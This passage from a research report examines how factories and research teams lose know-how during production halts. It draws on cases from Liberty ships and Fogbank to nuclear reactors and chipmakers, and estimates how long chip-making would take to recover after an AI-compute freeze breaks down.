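The best-known estimates come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple compared output and labour across 16 yards in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They concluded that knowledge gained through production decays rapidly, so a yard's total past output greatly overstates how much knowledge it still has. They estimated that yards retained around 75% of their knowledge from one month to the next, which would leave a yard with about 3% after a year without production.

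The study also found that later yards started out more productive than the first ones had, so some knowledge moved between yards. Once a yard was running, it no longer seemed to gain from the others' experience.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. The new data let him account for changes in what each yard was building. When a yard moves workers from Liberty ships to another type, it finishes fewer Liberty ships per worker, and a statistician who sees only the Liberty ships may mistake this for forgetting.

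An earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001), also casts doubt on the learning. It showed that estimates of the learning rate change once they include the yards' investment in equipment, and that part of the yards' gains came from lower quality. If machines explain much of the fall in cost, a yard that kept its machines would keep much of its productivity too.

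### The L-1011 airliner

Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examines the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of which Lockheed built 250. Deliveries fell from about 40 a year in 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978, then recovered for a few years. The labour needed for each aircraft rose again after the slump. An ordinary learning curve would not show this increase, because it depends only on the total number of aircraft built, which never falls. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month, so roughly 60% of it remained after a year.

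*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports a challenge to this result by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, while it was building the MD-80 airliner. They first looked at strikes, and found that costs at both companies rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers ran the production line during a strike, so the company kept its knowledge even though individual workers may have grown rusty.

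Kleiner and his co-authors then added parts shortages, strikes and airliners grounded for maintenance to their cost model. Grounded airliners affect the factory because airlines may ask it to strip spare parts from unfinished planes. With these factors included, the model followed actual MD-80 costs closely, even when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. For the L-1011, they lacked data on parts shortages and used a substitute, but forgetting again became much less important.

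The table applies the published retention rates and the two illustrative ones to the same 20% learning rate.

| Source of the rate | Experience kept each month | Cost on restart after one year | Cost on restart after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, if forgetting is zero | 100% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Illustrative | 99% | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |
| Benkard | About 96% | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
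| Illustrative | 95% | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Argote and colleagues | About 75% | 3 times | No meaningful figure |

In the last cell, the formula gives about 260 times the old cost. That is absurd, because a factory that has forgotten everything should do no worse than a beginner, and if a factory had built 1,000 units, its first would have cost only about nine times as much as its latest. The formula doesn't cap the cost at a beginner's level, so it becomes unreliable for long halts with fast forgetting.

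None of these factories stopped for five years. The economists inferred rates of forgetting from swings in output at companies that were still operating, or from strikes after which the same people came back. A long freeze would also remove the kind of managers who preserved know-how during the strikes at Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. The studies therefore probably understate the damage from a complete halt, even if Thompson and Kleiner are right that earlier researchers exaggerated forgetting at working factories.

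The dispute over parts shortages also matters less for a freeze than for economists. A company that restarts after years without orders is likely to find that some of its suppliers have closed, so its costs would rise even if its workers had forgotten nothing.

Experiments on individuals suggest that how much people forget depends on the kind of work. In the laboratory study *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid subjects spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device and to do a procedural task, then returned up to 114 days later. Thirty-one of the 35 produced usable results. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away. Forgetting was considerable for step-by-step tasks but may be negligible for tasks of continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. Much factory work consists of long sequences of steps,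 though factories, unlike the test subjects, can write the steps down.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for Trident submarine missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. About a decade later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, planned to refurbish the W76, which required more Fogbank.

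By then, almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and the agency had "kept few records of the process" in the 1980s, according to congressional auditors quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed, government labs forgot how to make parts*. The original production facility had also closed, so the agency had to build a new one.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos laboratory, describes the effort to make the material again. Engineers reconstructed the process from surviving records, but the material they made did not always work. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the final product needed, and that modern suppliers' cleaning removed it. The workers of the 1980s had never known that the impurity mattered, so better records or interviews with every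 retired worker would not have preserved this step, though a sample of the old ingredient might have.

*Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 audit by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008 and that addressing the production problems cost $69 million. The full recovery took longer than that year, because planning and construction had started years earlier.

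The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours nuclear arms reduction, argues that the audit is evidence of bad management rather than of a national lack of expertise. The auditors did find that the NNSA had not properly carried out its plan for the risks of making Fogbank. But remaking the material was risky because the people and records were gone. Better managers might have avoided the delay, which is a reason to think that a rich government can recover lost know-how at moderate cost when it wants one particular product badly enough.

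The NNSA also considered a substitute that would have been easier to make, but it could not show by computer simulation that the substitute would behave the same way inside a warhead. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which made it harder to work around the effects of the halt in production.

### Building reactors again

Restarting nuclear construction was a much larger effort. None of the reactors that American utilities have finished was started between 1979 and 2012. During that gap many experienced engineers and welders retired, and companies gave up the certificates they needed to make nuclear-grade parts. By the industry's own count, the number of American suppliers fell from about 400 in the early 1980s to about 80 by the late 2000s. No American plant could forge the largest steel parts for the new reactors, so the builders of two reactors at the Vogtle site in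 Georgia bought their reactor vessels from South Korea.

The owners had expected Vogtle's two reactors to cost about $14 billion and start operating in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost more than $35 billion and started in 2023 and 2024. A Louisiana factory that made large prefabricated sections for the plant had repeated trouble with quality and paperwork. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. That summer, the owners of two half-built reactors of the same type in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

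Projects whose builders had kept in practice or worked with an old design can help show whether lost skills explain all of this. The planned dates in the table are the owners' targets when work began.

| Reactor | Design | Builders' recent practice | Work began | Planned operation | Actual operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, United States | New (AP1000) | No new reactor begun since 1978 | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |
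| Flamanville 3, France | New (EPR) | Last reactor begun in 1991 | 2007 | 2012 | 2024 |
| Sanmen 1, China | New (AP1000) | Many reactors under construction | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |
| Taishan 1, China | New (EPR) | Many reactors under construction | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |
| Watts Bar 2, United States | Old, largely built before work stopped in 1985 | Operators running an identical reactor next door | 2007 | 2012 | 2016 |
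| Browns Ferry 1, United States | Old, shut since 1985 | Same owner had restarted two identical reactors | 2002 | 2007 | 2007 |

China had an active construction industry and still took about nine years to build each of the new designs, compared with ten for Vogtle 3. This suggests that the unfamiliar design accounts for most of Vogtle's construction time and the long gap for much less. The comparison is imperfect because the West's loss of skill also affected the Chinese projects, which depended on Western companies for designs and some components. Late pumps from an American manufacturer, for example, delayed Sanmen.

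The difference is bigger for the EPR. The French project took 17 years, and its cost rose from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion. Jean-Martin Folz, a former car industry executive who investigated the project for its owner in 2019, blamed unrealistic early estimates, an unfinished design and a general loss of skills in French industry. Inspectors had found many faulty welds.

Steady work does not guarantee falling costs, either. Arnulf Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) found that French reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them, even though the programme never paused. The designs kept getting larger and more complex, which raised costs by more than any learning by the builders lowered them. The learning curve in the worked example describes a factory that makes the same thing many times, so it fits reactors poorly.

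### Records, suppliers and staff

Browns Ferry 1 shows that a restart can go smoothly when an organization keeps both the reactor and the people who know how to do the work. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that owns the site, shut down all three reactors there in 1985 and restarted one in 1991 and another in 1995. It then spent five years and about $1.9 billion restarting Browns Ferry 1, under managers who had already restarted two reactors of the same design. The work finished close to its schedule and budget.

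The same company did worse at Watts Bar 2, which took nine years instead of five and cost about $4.7 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Its own review found that it had begun construction before completing enough of the engineering. The old reactor was less useful than it would have been with complete records, because nobody had an accurate picture of what remained to be done on it.

Documents are least useful where the original workers did not know which details mattered, as with Fogbank, and more useful when someone who has done the work can interpret them. A government that expected to lift a freeze could therefore preserve more know-how by running a small production line and keeping samples of its materials than by archiving every manual. Each unit would be expensive, a cost Britain accepted when it shared out its few armour orders, but the country would have a working line to expand after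 a breakdown.

Surviving suppliers may matter even more. Vogtle's builders could buy reactor vessels from South Korea because it had never stopped building reactors. Likewise, the later Liberty yards could start from what the first ones had learned. After a worldwide freeze on chip production, no foreign company would have stayed in practice, so recovery would probably be harder than after a national gap like the American one. If a country had stayed outside the freeze or cheated, others might recover faster by buying from it, provided it was willing to sell.

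A developer would also have to choose between remaking the last permitted chip and going straight to the chips that would have existed without the freeze. Remaking the old chip would use existing designs, proven recipes and any machines that still work, while the newer chips would require out-of-practice staff to solve new problems. Benkard found that Lockheed used only part of its experience with the original L-1011 even when it built a shortened version of the same plane. A restarted industry would probably do better to rebuild the old product first and improve it from there, which makes a leap to the pre-freeze trend less likely.

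If chip research had continued during the freeze, the newer product would be tempting because its design would already exist. But like the AP1000 reactor in 2013, it would be a design that nobody had manufactured.

### What research teams lose

Manufacturers record units and labour hours, but nobody has a comparable measure of what a research team knows. A few studies examine this knowledge indirectly.

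In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no team succeeded by using published descriptions alone, and that those that did succeed had personal contact with somebody who had already built one. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about bomb designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), based largely on interviews at American weapons laboratories. Designers rely on judgment they learn from older colleagues and confirm in tests. If design stopped for a generation, MacKenzie and Spinardi argue, people would have to partly reinvent the weapons, though they would know it could be done.

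Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) comes closest to measuring this loss. It compares how Allied bombing and the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars affected physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations for decades, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, from which departments eventually recovered.

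This suggests that a freeze that scatters researchers could do more lasting harm to a field than one that only takes away equipment. But many of the dismissed scientists were outstanding and never returned, whereas high enough salaries could bring back AI researchers who had taken other jobs, at least in the first years of a freeze. A lecture hall is also far easier to replace than a chip factory, so the small effect of bombing is weak evidence about the effect of losing hardware.

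*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, found a smaller loss when a single leading person is gone. After 112 eminent life scientists died during their careers, their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by a lasting 5% to 8%. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay and two co-authors, found that outsiders then published more in the dead scientists' fields. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become influential, so newcomers can make up for lost experts and occasionally improve on them.

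None of these studies covers a whole field that was stopped by law and later restarted, and AI differs from laser-building in ways that probably speed up recovery. A training method is stored as computer code, which runs the same way years later if somebody keeps a machine and the supporting software that can run it. Existing models, which a freeze on training would not normally destroy, can explain the code to a new team. But code seldom records failed experiments or the judgment needed to diagnose a very large training run that goes wrong. Laboratories could keep their logs of failed experiments, but few people outside the original teams would know how to use them, and engineers could not practise on very large runs again until the freeze ended.

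## How long it takes to rebuild chip-making

A research team can restart from saved code, but a chipmaker needs buildings, machines, suppliers and staff in working order at the same time. A freeze on producing advanced chips would let all four decay. A freeze on training runs or algorithms alone would not, nor would MIRI's draft agreement, which keeps factories making chips to existing designs.

### What an idle industry loses

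Factory buildings survive a pause better than the other parts of chip-making. Intel stopped work on Fab 42, a chip factory in Arizona, in January 2014 after spending about $1 billion on it. It resumed work in 2017 and opened the factory in 2020. The shell survived three idle years, but finishing and equipping it took about three more.

Production lines in operation are more delicate. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes a voltage drop of about 0.07 seconds in December 2010 at a memory-chip factory run by Toshiba and SanDisk. The plant took two days to return to full operation and lost a fifth of its output for the quarter. Wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, spend about three months going through hundreds of steps, and an interruption can ruin those in progress. Before a planned halt, operators could finish their wafers and seal the machines. Even so, the factory would have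 nothing to sell for about three months after restarting, and probably much longer while engineers readjusted every machine.

They would also have to recover the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

share of chips without a defect = e<sup>−A × D</sup>

A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The table compares a phone chip of 1 square centimetre with Nvidia's H100, which covers about 8.1. The defect rates are illustrative, and the lowest is typical of a mature process.

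| Defects per square centimetre | Phone chips without a defect | H100s without a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

Lost yield knowledge would therefore hurt AI chips far more than phone chips. Manufacturers limit the damage by switching off the faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest. The PlayStation 3's processor, for example, had eight cores, but Sony needed only seven of them to work.

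Chip factories also depend on the companies that make their machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost about $250 million each, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The German company Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors inside them. A freeze on advanced chips would end ASML's EUV orders, and the company could keep its specialists only if a government paid them or customers kept buying its older machines.

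Obscure suppliers can matter as much. In July 1993 an explosion wrecked a Japanese plant that made at least 60% of the world's supply of a resin for packaging chips. Within weeks the spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte, although manufacturers quickly identified substitutes. After a long freeze, many such suppliers might be missing at once.

The engineers would scatter too. After five years, most would still be of working age and might return for enough money, but after ten, many of the most experienced would have retired.

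### How long existing AI chips last

The chips already in data centres would wear out while the factories stood idle. Meta reported in 2024 that, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 unexpected interruptions and GPU memory faults caused another 72. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, the annual failure rate would be about 9%. The true rate of permanent loss was probably lower, since a restart or repair fixes some faults, but 54 days is too short to show how chips fail as they age.

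A longer record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs for about six years. A 2020 study of these GPUs, covering more than 100,000 years of combined operation, found that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed heat. Titan's GPU hardware also went through three rounds of rework, which would be difficult if the manufacturers had closed. Google said in 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still in full use, so such chips can last that long, but it did not say how many had failed along the way.

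The table shows how much of a stock of new chips would survive a freeze. The last row is based on the LessWrong participant's belief that most AI chips fail after about five years, and on the assumption that chip lifetimes cluster around that age.

| Failure assumption | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% fail each year (illustrative) | 86% | 74% |
| 9% fail each year (Meta's faults, all treated as permanent) | 62% | 39% |
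| Most fail at about five years | 50% | Almost none |

Operators could slow the losses by running chips cooler, storing some of them unused and stripping dead servers for parts. The remaining stock could still be large. If the world had the equivalent of 200 million H100s in 2029, as the *AI 2040* scenario assumes, a 9% annual failure rate would leave about 78 million in 2039.

### TSMC in Arizona

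A new chip factory can take years to start mass production even when everything except the site is in place. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced processors, announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began building in 2021. The first factory, which makes 4-nanometre chips (smaller numbers denote newer generations), started mass production in the last quarter of 2024 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges*, 2026), about four and a half years after the announcement.

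Low yield was not the obstacle at TSMC's Arizona plant. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a TSMC executive had put the plant's yield in trial production about four percentage points above that of comparable factories in Taiwan. The plant made a profit of $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production.

TSMC also became faster with practice. Its first Arizona factory took up to three years to build, but the company now needs four to five quarters to build a factory abroad, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). The second Arizona factory should begin mass production in the second half of 2027, a year earlier than TSMC first planned. TSMC will start moving equipment into the third in September 2027 and is already preparing the site of a fourth, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*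 (2026).

TSMC first committed $65 billion to three American factories, then added $100 billion. In July 2026 it announced another $100 billion, bringing its planned American spending to $265 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). A single 2-nanometre factory costs $25 billion to $35 billion.

Even TSMC has trouble with labour, visas and water, and it wants its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment to follow it. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026), a Russian digest of market reports, says a power failure at a gas supplier in 2025 ruined several thousand wafers and cut the quarter's profit by 99%. The report is secondhand, but it is consistent with what happened at Toshiba.

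TSMC took four and a half years with a proven recipe in Taiwan, experienced staff to send over, and machine makers working at full speed. After a worldwide freeze, a company would have the recipe only on paper. TSMC's time is therefore a fair guide to building a new factory while the rest of the industry is healthy. Restarting an old factory might take less time, and a company that had to wait for new machines to be made would take longer.

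### Rapidus in Japan

Japan's share of the world chip market fell from about 50% in the late 1980s to about 10% today, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). Japanese companies stopped developing new generations of processors at around 40 nanometres. Rapidus, a state-backed company launched in 2022, is trying to jump straight to 2 nanometres.

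Rapidus opened a pilot line on the island of Hokkaido in April 2025 and demonstrated working transistors that July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors* (2026). Mass production should start in the 2027 fiscal year at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year. A processor contains billions of transistors, so the share of processors that work will become clear only when Rapidus makes them in quantity.

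The Rapidus project needs about ¥4 trillion in total. The Japanese state had put in ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), and Tech Times expects the figure to pass ¥3 trillion, or about $19 billion, by the end of fiscal 2027. Private investors have been far more cautious, with 32 companies contributing ¥167.6 billion in the February funding round (Rapidus, 2026). *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that in July the company still had no customer committed to buying in volume.

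Five years from launch to mass production would be impressive for a newcomer, but Rapidus has had a lot of help. IBM developed the 2-nanometre transistor and keeps about ten engineers at the factory, and ASML supplied the EUV machines. *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans* (Jacobs, 2026) says the company still relies heavily on IBM's expertise. After a worldwide freeze, IBM's laboratory would have been idle too, and ASML might have nothing to deliver. Rapidus would no longer struggle to find customers, though, because those who can buy from TSMC today would have nowhere else to go.

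### China under export controls

China's chip industry has worked without full cooperation from the industry's leaders since 2019, when the United States restricted sales to the electronics company Huawei and the Netherlands withdrew permission to export EUV machines to China. The United States added sweeping controls in 2022. China has spent heavily in response. Three rounds of a national chip fund, set up in 2014, 2019 and 2024, total about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion), on top of other state support.

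Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020 and did not sell phones with its own Kirin processors again until August 2023, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (Global Times, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the new processors with older technology than the 5-nanometre process TSMC had used for Huawei's 2020 processor. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a newer Huawei chip found a denser 7-nanometre-class process that was still much less efficient than foreign ones. Six years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei still had not regained chips as advanced as those it had lost.

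SMIC prints these chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind, by exposing the same layer several times. This takes more steps, costs more and lowers the yield. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. By autumn 2026 SMIC was running close to full capacity and had record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026).

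The controls left large gaps China could use. By early 2026, its factories had acquired an estimated 343 immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, according to the South Korean newspaper 세계일보 (*美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까*, 2026). ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue for the year. Chinese companies have also started limited production of their own immersion machines (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026).

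EUV is harder. Reuters reports that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype machine in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. The Chinese government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The team depends on former ASML engineers, some recently retired, and on secondhand parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. The team has struggled most to obtain mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

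In October 2026 a Chinese start-up showed a prototype of one component, the light source, with an output of 15 watts. About 90% of it was built from Chinese parts, and it was three to five years from commercial use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light sources in ASML's commercial machines produce several hundred watts. The Russian-language article *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports that in November another company, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million, a small fraction of the price of one ASML machine, to improve its own prototype source.

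ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that the lack of EUV leaves China 10 to 15 years behind the leaders, according to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. The head of Zeiss also puts the gap at about 15 years, according to *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard* (Rahmoune, 2026). Both companies sell into this market, and Fouquet argues against cutting China off completely, which is easier to argue if China is far behind. The estimates are still compatible with a first Chinese EUV chip in 2030, because ASML needed from 2001 to 2019 to get from a working prototype to chips on sale.

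The Shenzhen project resembles what engineers would face if a freeze had destroyed the EUV industry, because they too would have old machines, scavenged parts and retired experts. If the project meets the insiders' date, it will produce its first chips about ten years after its recruitment drive began in 2019. After a freeze, former ASML and Zeiss staff could cooperate openly and share drawings, which would save time. But China can still buy components from a working industry, which would not exist after a worldwide freeze.

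A country trying to rebuild quickly could start without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, on a 7-nanometre process that didn't use them. The A100 has about a third of the H100's computing power. If a freeze left older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines running in factories that make chips for cars and appliances, their owners might resume making chips like the A100 within a few years.

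### Hard disks after the Thai floods

In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck factories central to about a quarter of the world's hard-disk production. The companies survived with their designs intact, and most of the industry elsewhere kept running. Western Digital, one of the main makers, restarted a flooded plant in December, but other flooded plants stayed shut until March 2012. Worldwide shipments recovered in September 2012, eleven months after the floods.

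Prices took longer to recover. The backup company Backblaze paid about 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011 and later paid as much as 6. The price did not return to its old level until September 2013, although industry forecasters had expected the market to recover within a year. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives no figures for repair costs or yield, but its price record is directly relevant to catch-up growth.

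Before the floods, the price of storage roughly halved every year. Gwern followed prices afterward and found no burst of faster progress once the factories reopened. Progress did not even return to its old speed. Annual halving from the higher price of August 2012 would have brought storage to 79 gigabytes per dollar two years later, but the actual figure was 33. Gwern argues that costs depend on production experience. If they did not, stored-up research might have produced a burst when production resumed.

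The floods were only one cause of the slowdown. Mergers had reduced the industry to three manufacturers with less reason to undercut one another, and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. Backblaze found that improvement was still slow in 2017, years after the factories had recovered, which suggests that some of the slowdown would have happened without the floods. The case is still a warning for a freeze on chips, because prices took two years to return to their old level even though the skills and suppliers were mostly intact.

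### What could make recovery quick

Chipmakers would not have to rediscover that EUV works or redesign the last generation of chips. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer whom Reuters interviewed about the Chinese project, thinks the existence of commercial EUV gives the Chinese an advantage because they are not starting from zero. Before a freeze, chipmakers could add to this advantage by filming experienced technicians, as the Shenzhen laboratory does, and by keeping sample materials, two aids that the engineers who remade Fogbank did not have.

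Demand for chip-making machines would be strong after a freeze, but extraordinary demand in 2026 has not increased their supply quickly. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and plans for about 110 in 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that supply will still fall short in 2027 and 2028, and that the first part of a new ASML site will open only in 2029. Even with large down payments from customers, the best-placed company in the world plans to multiply its output by only 2.5 in three years.

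A machine maker that had nearly closed would start from much lower output. If it made ten EUV machines in its first year and raised output by half each year, it would take about five more years to reach 80 machines a year. At 30% annual growth, it would take about eight.

Governments can pay for a crash programme and accept losses that investors would not. Japan plans to build factory buildings and equipment with public money and transfer them to Rapidus in exchange for shares. Money can buy parallel attempts, higher salaries and spare parts, but Rapidus still needed three years after its launch to produce working transistors with IBM's help.

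AI could shorten the engineering work. Nvidia says its software for calculating the patterns on lithography masks, which TSMC uses, lets 350 H100 systems do the work of 40,000 conventional ones. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests code, had simplified a circuit in one of its upcoming AI chips. Under a freeze on training, the best existing models could still read old manuals, diagnose faulty wafers and train new staff, but running them would compete with other uses for a shrinking stock of chips.

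No one knows how much time AI would save in a real factory. Suppose a rebuild takes ten years, and six of those years go to construction, polishing mirrors and waiting for test wafers. If AI made the other four years of work five times as fast, the rebuild would still take 6.8 years. AI could also shorten the six years of physical work if it found ways to learn more from each wafer, or if robots took over some of the construction.

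### The old level and the old trend

No published study estimates how long chip-making would take to recover from a freeze. The ranges in the table are this report's own estimates, based on the four cases. They give the time from the breakdown until the world again makes as much AI computing power per year as it did when the freeze began. They assume peace, generous funding and moderate help from AI.

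| Condition of the industry when the freeze breaks down | Years to regain the old output | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few production lines kept running, machine makers still in business | 1 to 2 | Hard-disk shipments; TSMC's recent building times |
| Factories idle for about five years, with machines preserved and part of the staff available | 2 to 5 | TSMC's first Arizona factory; Rapidus |
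| Factories idle for about ten years, with most machine makers closed | 5 to 10 | Rapidus without IBM and ASML; China |
| Factories and EUV machines destroyed, teams dispersed | 8 to 20 | Shenzhen's EUV project; ASML's own history |

These ranges are rough judgments, and the true figure for any given row has perhaps a one-in-three chance of falling outside its range. The last row overlaps with the 10 to 20 years that the proposer of dismantling guessed, but recovery could come sooner if former staff cooperate or countries settle for DUV. In every row, a laboratory could start using its surviving chips on the first day.

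Regaining the old output does not restore the level that would have existed without a freeze, because the trend would have kept rising. If F is the length of the freeze and R the years of rebuilding, the further time needed to regain the trend is

(F + R) × g ÷ (h − g)

where g is the number of times output doubled each year on the old trend, and h the number of times it doubles each year after the rebuild. Take a five-year freeze, three years of rebuilding and a trend of one doubling a year. Output then returns to its old level 256 times below the trend. If it quadruples every year from then on (h = 2), it catches up after another eight years. If it triples (h ≈ 1.58), it needs almost 14, and if it only doubles, it never catches up.

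Quadrupling every year would be very difficult. During the boom of 2025 to 2028, ASML plans to raise its output of EUV machines by an average of about 36% a year, so faster machines and better chip designs would have to supply nearly all the remaining growth. Some of those designs might be ready if chip research had continued during the freeze.

The EUV machines are the largest source of uncertainty. If they survive five years in storage and a small crew can restart them, the second row applies and might even be too pessimistic. If their mirrors and lasers degrade and nobody makes replacements, the industry could be close to the last row even if its factory buildings are intact. ASML's service engineers could probably narrow this range by mothballing a few old machines and trying to restart them some years later.
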